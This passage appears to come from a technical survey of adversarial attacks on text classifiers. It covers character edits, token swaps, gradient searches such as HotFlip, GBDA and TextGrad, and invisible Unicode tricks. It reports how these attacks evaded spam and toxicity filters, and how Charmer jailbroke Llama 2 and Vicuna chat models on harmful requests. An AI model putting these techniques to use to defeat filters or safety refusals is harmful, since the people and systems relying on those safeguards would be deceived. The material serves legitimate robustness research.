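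On film reviews averaging about 216 words, the attack succeeded on 95.2% of texts against logistic regression, 90.5% against a convolutional network and 86.7% against a recurrent one. It changed 4% to 7% of the words. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded on less than 3% of texts. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose important words. However, their attack also tests five changes per word, which may explain some of the difference.

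The kind of typo probably mattered less than the choice of word. These models turn any misspelling missing from the dictionary into the same "unknown" vector, so "folish" and "fooilsh" both effectively delete "foolish" from the input. BERT instead splits most misspellings into known pieces, which differ from one misspelling to another. The fifth change is a word replacement, so the success rates include word replacements as well as character edits.

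### Swapping pieces of words

Liu and colleagues went further with CWBA, an attack that also uses gradients to choose the new spelling. They observed that swapping one piece of a word for another has the same effect as changing characters, and that the model does have gradients for pieces.

First, the attack ranks words by the size of the gradient of the margin loss, averaged over each word's pieces. Second, it splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if BERT would have kept the word whole. It takes the longest piece it can find in each half of the word, and BERT's tokeniser divides what remains between them. "Dallas", for example, becomes "da", "##ll" and "##as". Third, it replaces the middle piece by representing it as a weighted mixture of every piece in the vocabulary and adjusting the weights by gradient descent. This is a continuous relaxation, like the method of Guo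 and colleagues for whole tokens.

Gradient descent lowers the sum $A + \alpha V + \beta D$, where $A$ is an adversarial loss, $V$ measures how different the new piece looks from the old one, and $D$ measures how much the length changes. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 2.

The adversarial loss applies the margin loss twice, to the mixture and to the most heavily weighted single piece, because a mixture can fool the model even when no real piece would. For the visual term, Liu and colleagues drew every piece in Helvetica and ran the pictures through an image network, so that the attack could favor replacements that look like the original, such as "Da11as" for "Dallas".

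On AG News, CWBA lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%. When it edited randomly chosen words instead of those selected using the gradient, accuracy fell only to 54.2%. Removing the visual and length penalties lowered accuracy from 3.2% to 2.4%, but more than doubled the number of character edits per text, from 17.3 to 37.8. This suggests that word selection accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, while the two penalties mainly limit the amount of editing.

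The model's tokeniser has to split the edited text again, and it may split a new word differently from the attack. For example, the pieces "bo", "sl" and "on" spell "boslon", which BERT splits into "bos" and "lon". This happened to 31.2% of the attacked words, but Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of attacks failed because of it. They suggest that most of the re-split words still mislead the model, which fits the idea that almost any unfamiliar split disrupts the model.

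### Charmer's search without gradients

Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses no gradients. It first adds an empty slot before the first character of a text and after every character, so the five characters of "Hello" become eleven positions. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a character's slot is a deletion, and exchanging one character for another is a replacement. Each edit changes only one position, because the later characters do not shift. The attack puts the edited text through the normal tokeniser, so it does not matter how many tokens a typo creates.

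The attack then repeats four steps:

1. It puts a space at each position in turn, or removes the space if one is already there, and runs the model to measure the loss.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
3. It tries every character in the alphabet, and an empty slot, at each of those positions.
4. It keeps the single most damaging text and stops if the model now gives a wrong answer.

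The loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The search tests positions again after every edit. It allows up to 20 edits on AG News and up to 10 on the other datasets.

The position test avoids most of the model runs that an exhaustive search would need. Texts in SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, have about 214 positions on average, and the attack uses an alphabet of 55 characters, so trying every combination would take about 12,000 runs per edit. With the position test, Charmer needs 214 runs to rank the positions and 1,120 to try the characters, or about 1,300 in total. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the attack succeeded far more often with 20 positions chosen this way than with 20 random ones, and that using more than 20 added little.

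The table gives their results for a BERT classifier on AG News. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one. The TextBugger results are for its query-based version.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Levenshtein distance | Seconds per text |
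|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | No | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.5 |
| CWBA | Yes | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.2 |
| Charmer, gradient version | Yes | 86.94% | 7.33 | 8.2 |
| Charmer-Fast (one position) | No | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | No | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.7 |

Charmer succeeded more often than CWBA with less than a quarter of the character edits. It was also about twenty times faster, even though it runs the model over a thousand times per edit. Its trials are independent of each other, so a graphics processor can run many at once, while each of CWBA's gradient steps has to wait for the last. Liu and colleagues report only about six queries per text for CWBA, but that figure can't include the optimisation, which takes up to 300 gradient steps each time. CWBA's success rate is lower here than in Liu and colleagues' own test, where the drop in accuracy corresponds to about 97%, but the two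 groups attacked different BERT classifiers.

CWBA and Charmer produced very different edits of a news item that begins "Fears for T N pension after talks". CWBA's version reads "fe±rs for t n pen8314ion af1408er ta322ks", and Charmer's reads "Fears for T E pension :fter talks". Both changed the item's classification from Business to Sci/Tech. In "pen8314ion", CWBA replaced one letter with four digits despite the length penalty, probably because the penalty applies to the average length of the pieces in the mixture, and the piece that the attack finally draws can be longer than that average.

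CWBA and Charmer differ too much for a comparison between them to isolate the value of gradients, but the gradient version of Charmer gives better evidence. It gives every candidate text a weight, feeds the model a weighted average of their embeddings, raises the loss by gradient ascent on the weights, and then takes the text with the largest weight. The candidates are whole edited texts that have already been through the tokeniser, so the method doesn't need a gradient for individual characters. It still did worse than measuring the loss directly, with 86.94% against 98.51% on AG News and 72.64% against 97.01% on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that the tokeniser is not the only reason gradients do poorly here. An average of several edited texts does not correspond to any real text. The experiment did not test using gradients to make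 a shortlist and then running the model on it, which is the approach the earlier evidence supports.

HotFlip rules out edits that produce another known word, but Charmer's standard version does not. On MNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, Charmer succeeded on every text with an average of 1.14 edits. A single edit can turn "not" into "now", so in some of these successes the correct answer could have changed along with the model's, and Levenshtein distance doesn't measure how often that happened.

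### Larger models and deployed filters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open chat models from 2023. They turned the models into classifiers with prompts such as "Is the given review positive or negative?" and compared the probabilities of the possible next words. To save time, they used Charmer-Fast and first masked each token to find the ones that mattered most.

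| Task | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: distance | Vicuna: success | Vicuna: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 95.47% | 2.55 | 91.89% | 2.47 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 93.51% | 2.40 | 98.35% | 2.04 |
| Does the sentence follow? (RTE) | 97.10% | 1.68 | 89.05% | 1.56 |

Having billions of parameters did little to protect these models against two or three wrong characters. However, the models are small and old by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

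The same study compared Charmer with Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 50 harmful requests that chat models should refuse. Both attacks got Vicuna to comply every time, but Charmer changed 3.44 characters on average, while the gradient attack changed 35.26. On Llama 2, Charmer succeeded on 94% of requests with a distance of 28.02, and the gradient attack succeeded on 86% with a distance of 76.74. The gradient attack's distances are larger partly because it appends a whole string to the request and doesn't minimize the string's length.

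Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested three phone apps, three online services and 11 open models that filter text messages. They took the 500 most frequent keywords in spam messages and changed at most one character in each, leaving links and phone numbers intact so that the spam would still work. This needs no gradient, because the attacker can choose which words to change from word counts in old spam. They also tried synonyms and the invisible edits described below. All the systems were vulnerable.

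The best filtering app missed 8% of unaltered spam, and one online service missed 85%. An attack's success rate on such a filter means little unless it counts only messages the filter would otherwise have caught. Many of the open models are versions of BERT or its close relatives, so the study is better evidence about filters in use in 2026 than about the newest language models.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

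A careful reader can see all the edits described so far. Early work on look-alike characters reduced the visible difference without removing it. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced characters with visually similar ones and found that models' performance dropped substantially, while people were affected mildly or not at all.

The limiting case is an edit that changes the stored text and leaves the displayed text the same. A computer stores each character as a number, its Unicode code point, and different code points can produce the same shape on screen or no shape at all. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, call an edit imperceptible if a standard display shows no change, or a change too subtle for an average reader to notice in common fonts. They describe four kinds:

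| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike (homoglyph) | Replaces a character with one of the same shape from another script | Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" |
| Invisible character | Adds a character that has no width | Zero-width space |
| Reordering | Stores characters in one order and displays them in another | Right-to-left override |
| Deletion | Adds a character and a backspace that removes it from view | "q" followed by a backspace |

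Replacing one letter in "paypal" with a Cyrillic letter changed Google Translate's Russian output from "PayPal" to the word for "father". Backspaces hidden in the insult "You are a coward and a fool" lowered a classifier's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. In a third example, a control character before the account number 4321 makes it display as 1234. The reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation names account 4321.

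The mechanism is mostly a more severe form of the tokeniser problem. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that many of these characters are missing from a model's vocabulary, so the tokeniser turns the affected text into an unknown token or the wrong word pieces. Boucher and colleagues report that one injected character can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three can break most of the models they tested.

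Their search is a genetic algorithm that uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. TextAttack, a library of ready-made attacks, implements it with differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specifies which characters to inject and where. The method creates new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, and keeps those that damage the model's output more. Fact-Saboteurs used the same method against a BERT classifier, and the search often altered names and main verbs, the words on which a claim depends. A gradient would add little for characters outside the vocabulary, because they all share the entry for the unknown token.

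These edits also expose a flaw in measuring imperceptibility by counting changed characters. Boucher and colleagues print a string that looks like "123" but contains 97 invisible characters after the digits. Its Levenshtein distance from a plain "123" is 97, whereas the visible change from "mood" to "mooP" has a distance of only 1.

Spammers and fraudsters used such tricks before researchers tried them on language models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 zero-width characters suitable for an attack and describes a 2018 phishing campaign that hid zero-width characters in web links to get past Microsoft's email security. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies all four kinds of edit to source code given to GPT models.

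These edits work only if the special characters reach the model, and software along the way may remove or damage them. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending ten messages of each type from one phone to an Android phone and an iPhone, over ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. The look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact on both phones. Reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character before the messages were sent.

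## Word and token replacements

Replacing a whole word leaves no misspelling for a reader to notice, but it is more likely than a character edit to change the meaning. Word-level attacks therefore need to restrict which words can replace which, as well as estimate which swap will mislead the model.

### HotFlip with near-synonyms

Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to a convolutional network that reads whole words and labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The flip score stays the same, except that the gradient now has an entry for every word in the vocabulary at each position. To protect the meaning, they added three rules:

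1. The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
2. The two words must be the same part of speech.
3. The attack may not replace stop words, which are very common words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself.

*OutFlip* (2021) uses HotFlip to generate off-topic requests for training a classifier. It describes the first two rules as constraints on the attack, which makes the swap with the highest flip score among those that satisfy both.

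Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found adversarial edits of one or two words for only 41 sentences, or 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. Three of their swaps were:

| Original wording | Word replaced | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort | pleasing | satisfying |
| 'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse | good | terrific |
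| culkin exudes none of the charm | exudes | infuses |

The second review is clearly negative, and "terrific" makes the sarcasm stronger. The network presumably gave too much weight to one positive word. The third swap passes all three rules but produces bad English, because an actor can exude charm but can't infuse it in the same sense.

The 2% figure depends heavily on the restrictions. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reran HotFlip on the same kind of sentence with looser restrictions. It allowed 50 candidates for each word, drawn from a language model instead of a similarity threshold, and let HotFlip change up to 25% of the words. HotFlip then misled a BERT classifier on 56.07% of the sentences. With a limit of 5%, or one word in a sentence of 20, it succeeded on 9.26%. The 2% figure came from a different victim model, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came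 from each change.

The same experiment included a greedy search that used the same candidate lists and budget, but it measured the effect of each change by running the model instead of using gradients.

| Victim model | HotFlip: success | Greedy search: success |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.07% | 87.79% |
| RoBERTa | 23.30% | 91.12% |
| ALBERT | 18.35% | 88.47% |

RoBERTa and ALBERT are later models similar in design to BERT. Since both attacks had the same words to choose from, the gap is good evidence that the first-order estimate often picks the wrong swap. The gap was smaller on some other tasks; against BERT on news items, HotFlip succeeded on 49.27% of texts and greedy search on 60.35%. These results fit the earlier finding by Chan and colleagues that a gradient is better for making a shortlist than for making the final choice.

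HotFlip's score is still used to attack models that produce a score instead of a label. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* applies it to search systems and to reward models, which grade the answers of other language models during training. The calculation is the same, but the attacker looks for swaps that raise the model's score, for example to move a document up a list of search results.

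### Using the gradient only to rank words

Some attacks use the gradient only to decide which words to replace first, and choose the replacements by another method. TextBugger's white-box version worked this way in 2018. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used the idea to make an attack fast enough to run repeatedly while training a model.

Trying every combination of replacements would take too long, so most attacks put the words in order of importance and work through them one at a time. TextFooler finds that order by deleting each word in turn, which takes one run of the model per word. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, gets it from a single forward and backward pass. The importance of word $x_i$ is

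$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1,$$

which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient with respect to the word's embedding $e_i$. If the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, A2T takes the average over the pieces.

A2T then moves down the list and replaces each word with a near neighbour from counter-fitted embeddings. Ordinary embeddings tend to place words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. Counter-fitting adjusts the embeddings to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. A2T also requires each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and it rejects texts whose sentence embedding differs too much from the original's.

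Yoo and Qi timed the attacks against a BERT classifier on 1,000 long film reviews. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds. Replacing its deletion ranking with the gradient ranking cut the time to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988 seconds. Much of A2T's further speedup probably came from using a smaller model to compare sentences.

According to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), this ranking has a weakness because it uses the size of the gradient but not its direction. Suppose the gradient at one word is (3, 0), and the word's only synonym would change the embedding by (0, 1). The word's importance is 3, but the estimated effect of the swap is zero. At another word, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and a synonym would change the embedding by (0.4, −0.4). Its importance is only 1, but the estimated effect is 0.4. A2T would start with the first word, even though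 the second swap has the larger estimated effect.

How a method scores words split into pieces also affects the ranking. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a method for detecting adversarial edits, uses a similar ranking but adds up the pieces' gradients instead of averaging them. A word split into three pieces then scores three times as high as an unsplit word whose gradient is the same size as each piece's.

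It is hard to tell how much the ranking affects success, because published attacks also differ in their replacement words and similarity rules. Yoo and Qi reported these success rates against normally trained BERT classifiers. BAE is a query-based attack. The last column covers a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attack | Ranks words by | Replacements from | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
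|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Gradient | Counter-fitted embeddings | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| TextFooler | Deletion | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% | 97.5% |
| A2T-MLM | Gradient | BERT | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% | 77.9% |
| BAE | Deletion | BERT | 60.5% | 52.6% | 37.8% | 76.7% |

Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's low success rates to its strict similarity rules, so TextFooler's lead over A2T may not mean that gradients rank words badly. A2T-MLM and BAE both take replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words from the rest of a sentence. A2T-MLM, which ranks words by gradient, did better than BAE on three of the four datasets and much worse on the fourth. This is consistent with the two rankings being about equally good, in which case the gradient's main advantage is speed.

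A masked language model predicts words that fit the sentence but may not keep the original word's meaning. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of A2T-MLM's successful attacks changed the text's meaning entirely, which would make the attacked model's new predictions correct.

Researchers still used both versions as tests in 2026, with opposite results. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared A2T with BAE and with their own genetic search, GAversary, which combines and mutates lists of word replacements. These are their results for BERT on short film reviews, where the model was 84.24% accurate before the attacks:

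| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.76% | 12.03% | 17.73 |
| BAE | 36.49% | 13.73% | 63.07 |
| GAversary | 19.51% | 20.74% | 132.63 |

A2T did the least damage and needed by far the fewest runs. Singh and colleagues compare it with the others as a black-box attack, but its ranking requires access to the model's weights. Their examples also show a problem with choosing neighbours by embedding. In a news item about a vote in the US Senate, A2T replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday". The two words occur in similar contexts and are the same part of speech, but the edited item gives the wrong day.

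Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WADBERT*, tested A2T-MLM on a classifier that detects attacks hidden in web requests. It succeeded on 35.10% of requests in one dataset and 36.30% in the other, compared with 24.47% and 31.30% for CLARE, the best of four query-based attacks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gradient ranking found the words that most influenced the classifier. However, web requests must follow an exact syntax, and they note that their measurements don't guarantee that the edited requests were still valid or still malicious. The result therefore shows that the classifier is sensitive to such edits, but not that an attacker could use them.

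### GBDA: searching over probabilities

HotFlip and A2T edit an actual text at each step. GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), by Guo and colleagues, instead adjusts the probability of every token at every position and produces a text only at the end. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them.

The attack stores its state in a matrix $\Theta$, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Applying softmax to row $i$ gives the probabilities $\pi_i$ of the tokens at position $i$. For a text of 20 tokens and BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, the matrix has about 600,000 entries.

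Guo and colleagues initially set the entry for the original token in each row to 12 or 15 and every other entry to 0. With BERT's vocabulary, a value of 12 gives the original token a probability of $e^{12}/(e^{12} + 29{,}999)$, or about 84%, and a value of 15 gives it about 99%. The search therefore begins close to the original text, and gradient descent has to raise the scores of other tokens before they are likely to appear.

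The aim is to find a matrix whose texts mislead the model on average:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta}\ \ell(z, y; h),$$

where $P_\Theta$ is the distribution of texts $z$ that the matrix defines. Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing event, though, so the loss on a drawn text doesn't vary smoothly with the scores. Guo and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-softmax.

### Drawing tokens with the Gumbel-softmax

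The method starts from a procedure that draws each token with exactly its softmax probability. For each token, the procedure computes a random number $g = -\ln(-\ln u)$, called Gumbel noise, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. It adds this number to the token's score, then picks the token with the highest total.

This separates the randomness from the scores, but picking the highest total is still a sudden choice. Raising the runner-up's score slightly normally changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice with a softmax of the totals:

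$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}.$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how close the result is to a single token. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, and that their totals after adding noise are 2.0 for "mood", 1.5 for "spirit" and 0 for "state":

| Temperature | mood | spirit | state |
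|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

At a low temperature the mixture is nearly a real token, which is what the victim model will eventually receive, but the gradient can become very weak. At temperature $T$, the derivative of a token's share $p$ of the mixture with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)/T$. For "mood" this is 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and less than a billionth at 0.02. The temperature must therefore be low enough for the mixtures to resemble text and high enough for the gradient to keep updating the scores.

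The model can't look up a mixture in its embedding table, so GBDA gives it a weighted average of embeddings:

$$e(\tilde\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \tilde\pi_{i,j}\, e(j).$$

At a temperature of 1, the example becomes a mix of 57% of the embedding of "mood", 35% of "spirit" and 8% of "state". If one token had 100% of the weight, the formula would return that token's ordinary embedding. Every step from the scores to the loss is smooth, so a backward pass can compute the gradient for the entire matrix.

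Another approach gives the model real tokens instead of mixtures. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) describes a setting in the PyTorch software library that passes only the top token forward but uses the mixture's gradient in the backward pass. As a result, the gradient no longer exactly matches the calculation that produced the loss.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the mixtures without Gumbel noise to compute how the embeddings of two models respond to small changes in the input. It aims to analyse how vulnerable a model is, and does not produce any edited text.

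### The loss and the final text

GBDA has no edit budget. It relies on two penalties in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\ell_{\text{margin}}(e(\tilde\pi), y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \text{NLL}_g(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \big(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the margin loss from the first section. The second measures how unlikely the text is under a language model $g$, and the third uses BERTScore, $R_{\text{BERT}}$, which compares the tokens of two texts by their contextual embeddings. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and tried values of $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ from 20 to 200. If $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 50, a 0.1 drop in BERTScore adds 5 to the loss.

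The margin loss reaches zero once a wrong class leads by the margin $\kappa$. While the loss is zero, only the penalties affect the scores, and they push the text back towards fluency and the original meaning until the lead falls below the margin. The experiments used margins of 3, 5 and 10. The attack makes 100 updates to the matrix, each using ten random mixtures.

The language model must take the same mixtures as input as the victim model does, so the two need the same vocabulary. BERT predicts missing words rather than the next one, so Guo and colleagues had to train a separate next-token model with BERT's tokeniser. An attacker would have to do the same for any victim model whose vocabulary no existing next-token model shares.

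After the last update, the attack samples real tokens from the resulting probabilities. A sampled text may fail to mislead the model even if the mixtures succeeded, so Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first that works. The same probabilities can produce many different adversarial edits of one text.

As with CWBA, the tokeniser may split the finished text differently from the attack. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the pieces "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokeniser splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, compared with 31.2% of attacked words in CWBA. They found that the affected texts still misled the model, and they measured all their results after retokenising. An attacker could also keep drawing samples until one retokenises to the same tokens.

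The matrix has a fixed number of rows, so GBDA can only replace tokens. Inserting or deleting one would move all the later tokens to different rows. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the edits less natural, because changing one word often requires adding or removing another.

### What GBDA achieved

Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2, the English–German model XLM and BERT, using 1,000 texts per task. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, then the sentence-embedding similarity between the original and edited texts.

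| Task | BERT | XLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% → 2.5%, 0.82 | 94.4% → 5.4%, 0.87 | 94.8% → 6.6%, 0.90 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 99.2% → 7.1%, 0.80 | 99.1% → 7.6%, 0.80 | 99.2% → 5.2%, 0.91 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% → 4.7%, 0.92 | 96.3% → 3.4%, 0.93 | 97.8% → 2.9%, 0.94 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 93.0% → 3.0%, 0.92 | 87.6% → 0.1%, 0.97 | 93.8% → 7.6%, 0.98 |

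On AG News, GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, so it succeeded on about 97% of the items that BERT had classified correctly. The query-based BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only to 10.6%. GBDA's similarity scores tend to be higher for the reviews than for the topic tasks, possibly because reviews are longer, so replacing a few tokens changes them less. These scores are averages, and the attack has no upper limit on edits, so individual texts could change much more.

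Guo and colleagues tested the fluency penalty by running the attack on GPT-2 with and without it. They printed two pairs of examples and gave no success rates. One original is a news item about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union. With the penalty, "European Commission" became "eurozone Union" and the talks were with "Barcelona" instead of Turkey. Without it, the item referred to the "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". In these examples, the penalty clearly helped to produce real words, but it didn't preserve the facts.

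The examples don't show how much the penalty reduces the attack's success rate, because Guo and colleagues printed only successful edits. In both pairs, the attack misled the model with and without the penalty, and the model was at least as confident in its wrong answer when the penalty was used.

### TextGrad: where to edit and what to insert

The TextGrad attack of Hou and colleagues also uses probabilities and gradient descent, but it has far fewer choices. It uses separate variables for the position of an edit and the replacement. (An unrelated tool for improving prompts has the same name.)

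The first step is to make a list of candidate replacements for each position. TextGrad gives the original sentence to a masked language model without hiding any words, and takes the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability at each position. One forward pass covers the whole sentence. Because the input includes the original word, the candidates tend to be closer to it in meaning than if it were hidden.

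TextGrad replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that are not stop words. It discards candidate replacements that are word fragments or that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists as opposites of the original word.

The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack edits position $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The variable $u_{ij}$ is 1 if the attack chooses candidate $s_{ij}$ for that position, and 0 otherwise. In terms of embeddings, the model receives this at position $i$:

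$$e_i = (1 - z_i)\, e(x_i) + z_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_{ij}\, e(s_{ij}), \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k, \quad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1.$$

The number of candidates per position is $m$, and $k$ is the edit budget. TextGrad lets the variables take any value from 0 to 1 during the search and treats them as probabilities. It then repeats three operations:

1. **Sample.** It draws 20 versions of the text, setting each $z_i$ to 1 with its current probability and choosing a candidate in the same way.
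2. **Take a gradient step.** It computes the gradient on each version, averages the 20 results and moves the probabilities in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. **Project.** It moves the probabilities to the nearest values that satisfy the budget and the other limits.

Sampling means that the model always processes real tokens, where GBDA gives it mixtures. The gradient is still closely related to HotFlip's. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and $\hat s_i$ is the candidate drawn there, the formula above gives

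$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = g_i \cdot \big(e(\hat s_i) - e(x_i)\big).$$

This is the first-order estimate for swapping $x_i$ with $\hat s_i$. HotFlip computes it on one text and immediately makes the best swap. TextGrad averages it over 20 versions of the text and changes the probabilities gradually, so one bad estimate does less harm. The average also partly accounts for other edits that may occur at the same time.

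TextGrad's projection step keeps the average number of edits within the budget. Suppose the budget is one edit, and a gradient step leaves four positions with edit probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 2.3. TextGrad subtracts the same amount from each and sets negative results to zero. Subtracting 0.4 gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1. With these probabilities, a quarter of draws would still exceed the budget by editing two or three positions, so a strict limit on every text requires a separate check.

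The loss combines the margin loss, with $\kappa = 0$, and a fluency term:

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\big(\ell_{\text{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{mlm}}(x_i)\big).$$

The function $\ell_{\text{mlm}}$ is the masked language model's loss for a word, which is high when the word fits the sentence badly. If the original word has a loss of 2 and its replacement a loss of 5, the edit adds 3 to the fluency term. A replacement that fits better than the original lowers the fluency term.

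After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 final texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If none succeeds, it starts again from different probabilities, up to ten times.

### What TextGrad achieved

These are Hou and colleagues' results for a BERT classifier on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. BBA is a query-based attack that uses a statistical model to decide which edits to try next.

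| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 82.84% | 431 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.44% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BAE | No | 86.62% | 287 | 1.15 |
| BBA | No | 85.96% | 421 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.70% | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.51% | 266 | 3.65 |

TextGrad had the highest success rate and the lowest perplexity, and took about a third as long as GBDA, but it was still two to four times slower than the three simplest query-based attacks. Its lead in perplexity comes partly from its final step, which selects from 20 texts the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. The other attacks did not include this selection, and Hou and colleagues scored all the attacks with GPT-XL, a larger model of the same family as GPT-2.

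The budget made a large difference to every attack:

| Share of words the attack may change | HotFlip | Best other attack | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.26% | 20.11% | 31.56% |
| 10% | 27.48% | 53.60% | 56.78% |
| 15% | 39.80% | 72.35% | 77.73% |
| 20% | 49.65% | 84.85% | 88.74% |
| 25% | 56.07% | 87.79% | 93.51% |
| 30% | 59.96% | 92.03% | 95.81% |

The table leaves out GBDA, which has no budget to vary. The headline result of 93.51% used a budget that allows five replacements in a 20-word sentence, or a quarter of the words. With one replacement, TextGrad failed on more than two-thirds of sentences. The success rate also doesn't measure whether edits preserve meaning, and human readers gave the original label to fewer than half of a sample of TextGrad's successful edits.

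Hou and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter by removing the restarts, and then the random sampling as well. The last column shows the greedy search from the HotFlip comparison, which generated candidates in the same way.

| Task | TextGrad | Without restarts | Without restarts or sampling | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.51% | 90.27% | 78.30% | 87.79% |
| MNLI | 94.08% | 91.90% | 85.44% | 88.17% |
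| RTE | 71.91% | 67.42% | 58.99% | 60.67% |
| QNLI | 70.48% | 65.26% | 55.05% | 67.95% |
| AG News | 74.51% | 68.87% | 54.23% | 60.35% |

Gradient descent did worse than greedy search on all five tasks without sampling, but better on four with sampling and no restarts. The gradients were more useful when the attack computed them on many real texts than when it relied only on a smooth version of the problem. This agrees with the poor results of averaged embeddings in Charmer's gradient version.

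TextGrad didn't have the highest success rate in every test. Against BERT on AG News, BBA succeeded on 74.70% of items and TextGrad on 74.51%, and BBA's texts had about half the perplexity of TextGrad's.

### Whole vocabulary or short lists

GBDA and TextGrad differ mainly in how they keep an edit from becoming too obvious:

| | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Possible replacements | The whole vocabulary | Up to 50 candidates per position in a typical list |
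| Limit on the number of edits | None; larger changes cost more | A budget |
| Protection of meaning | BERTScore penalty | Choice of candidates and filters |
| Protection of fluency | Language-model penalty | Masked-language-model penalty and final selection |
| Numbers to adjust for 20 tokens | About 600,000 | About 1,000 |

GBDA searches the whole vocabulary, so it can find replacements that no list would contain. Its penalties apply to the text as a whole, so it can keep one awkward word if the rest of the text compensates. The penalties discourage bad edits but don't rule them out. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", which arguably changed the correct answer as well as the model's answer. TextGrad couldn't make that edit because it never replaces words like "no".

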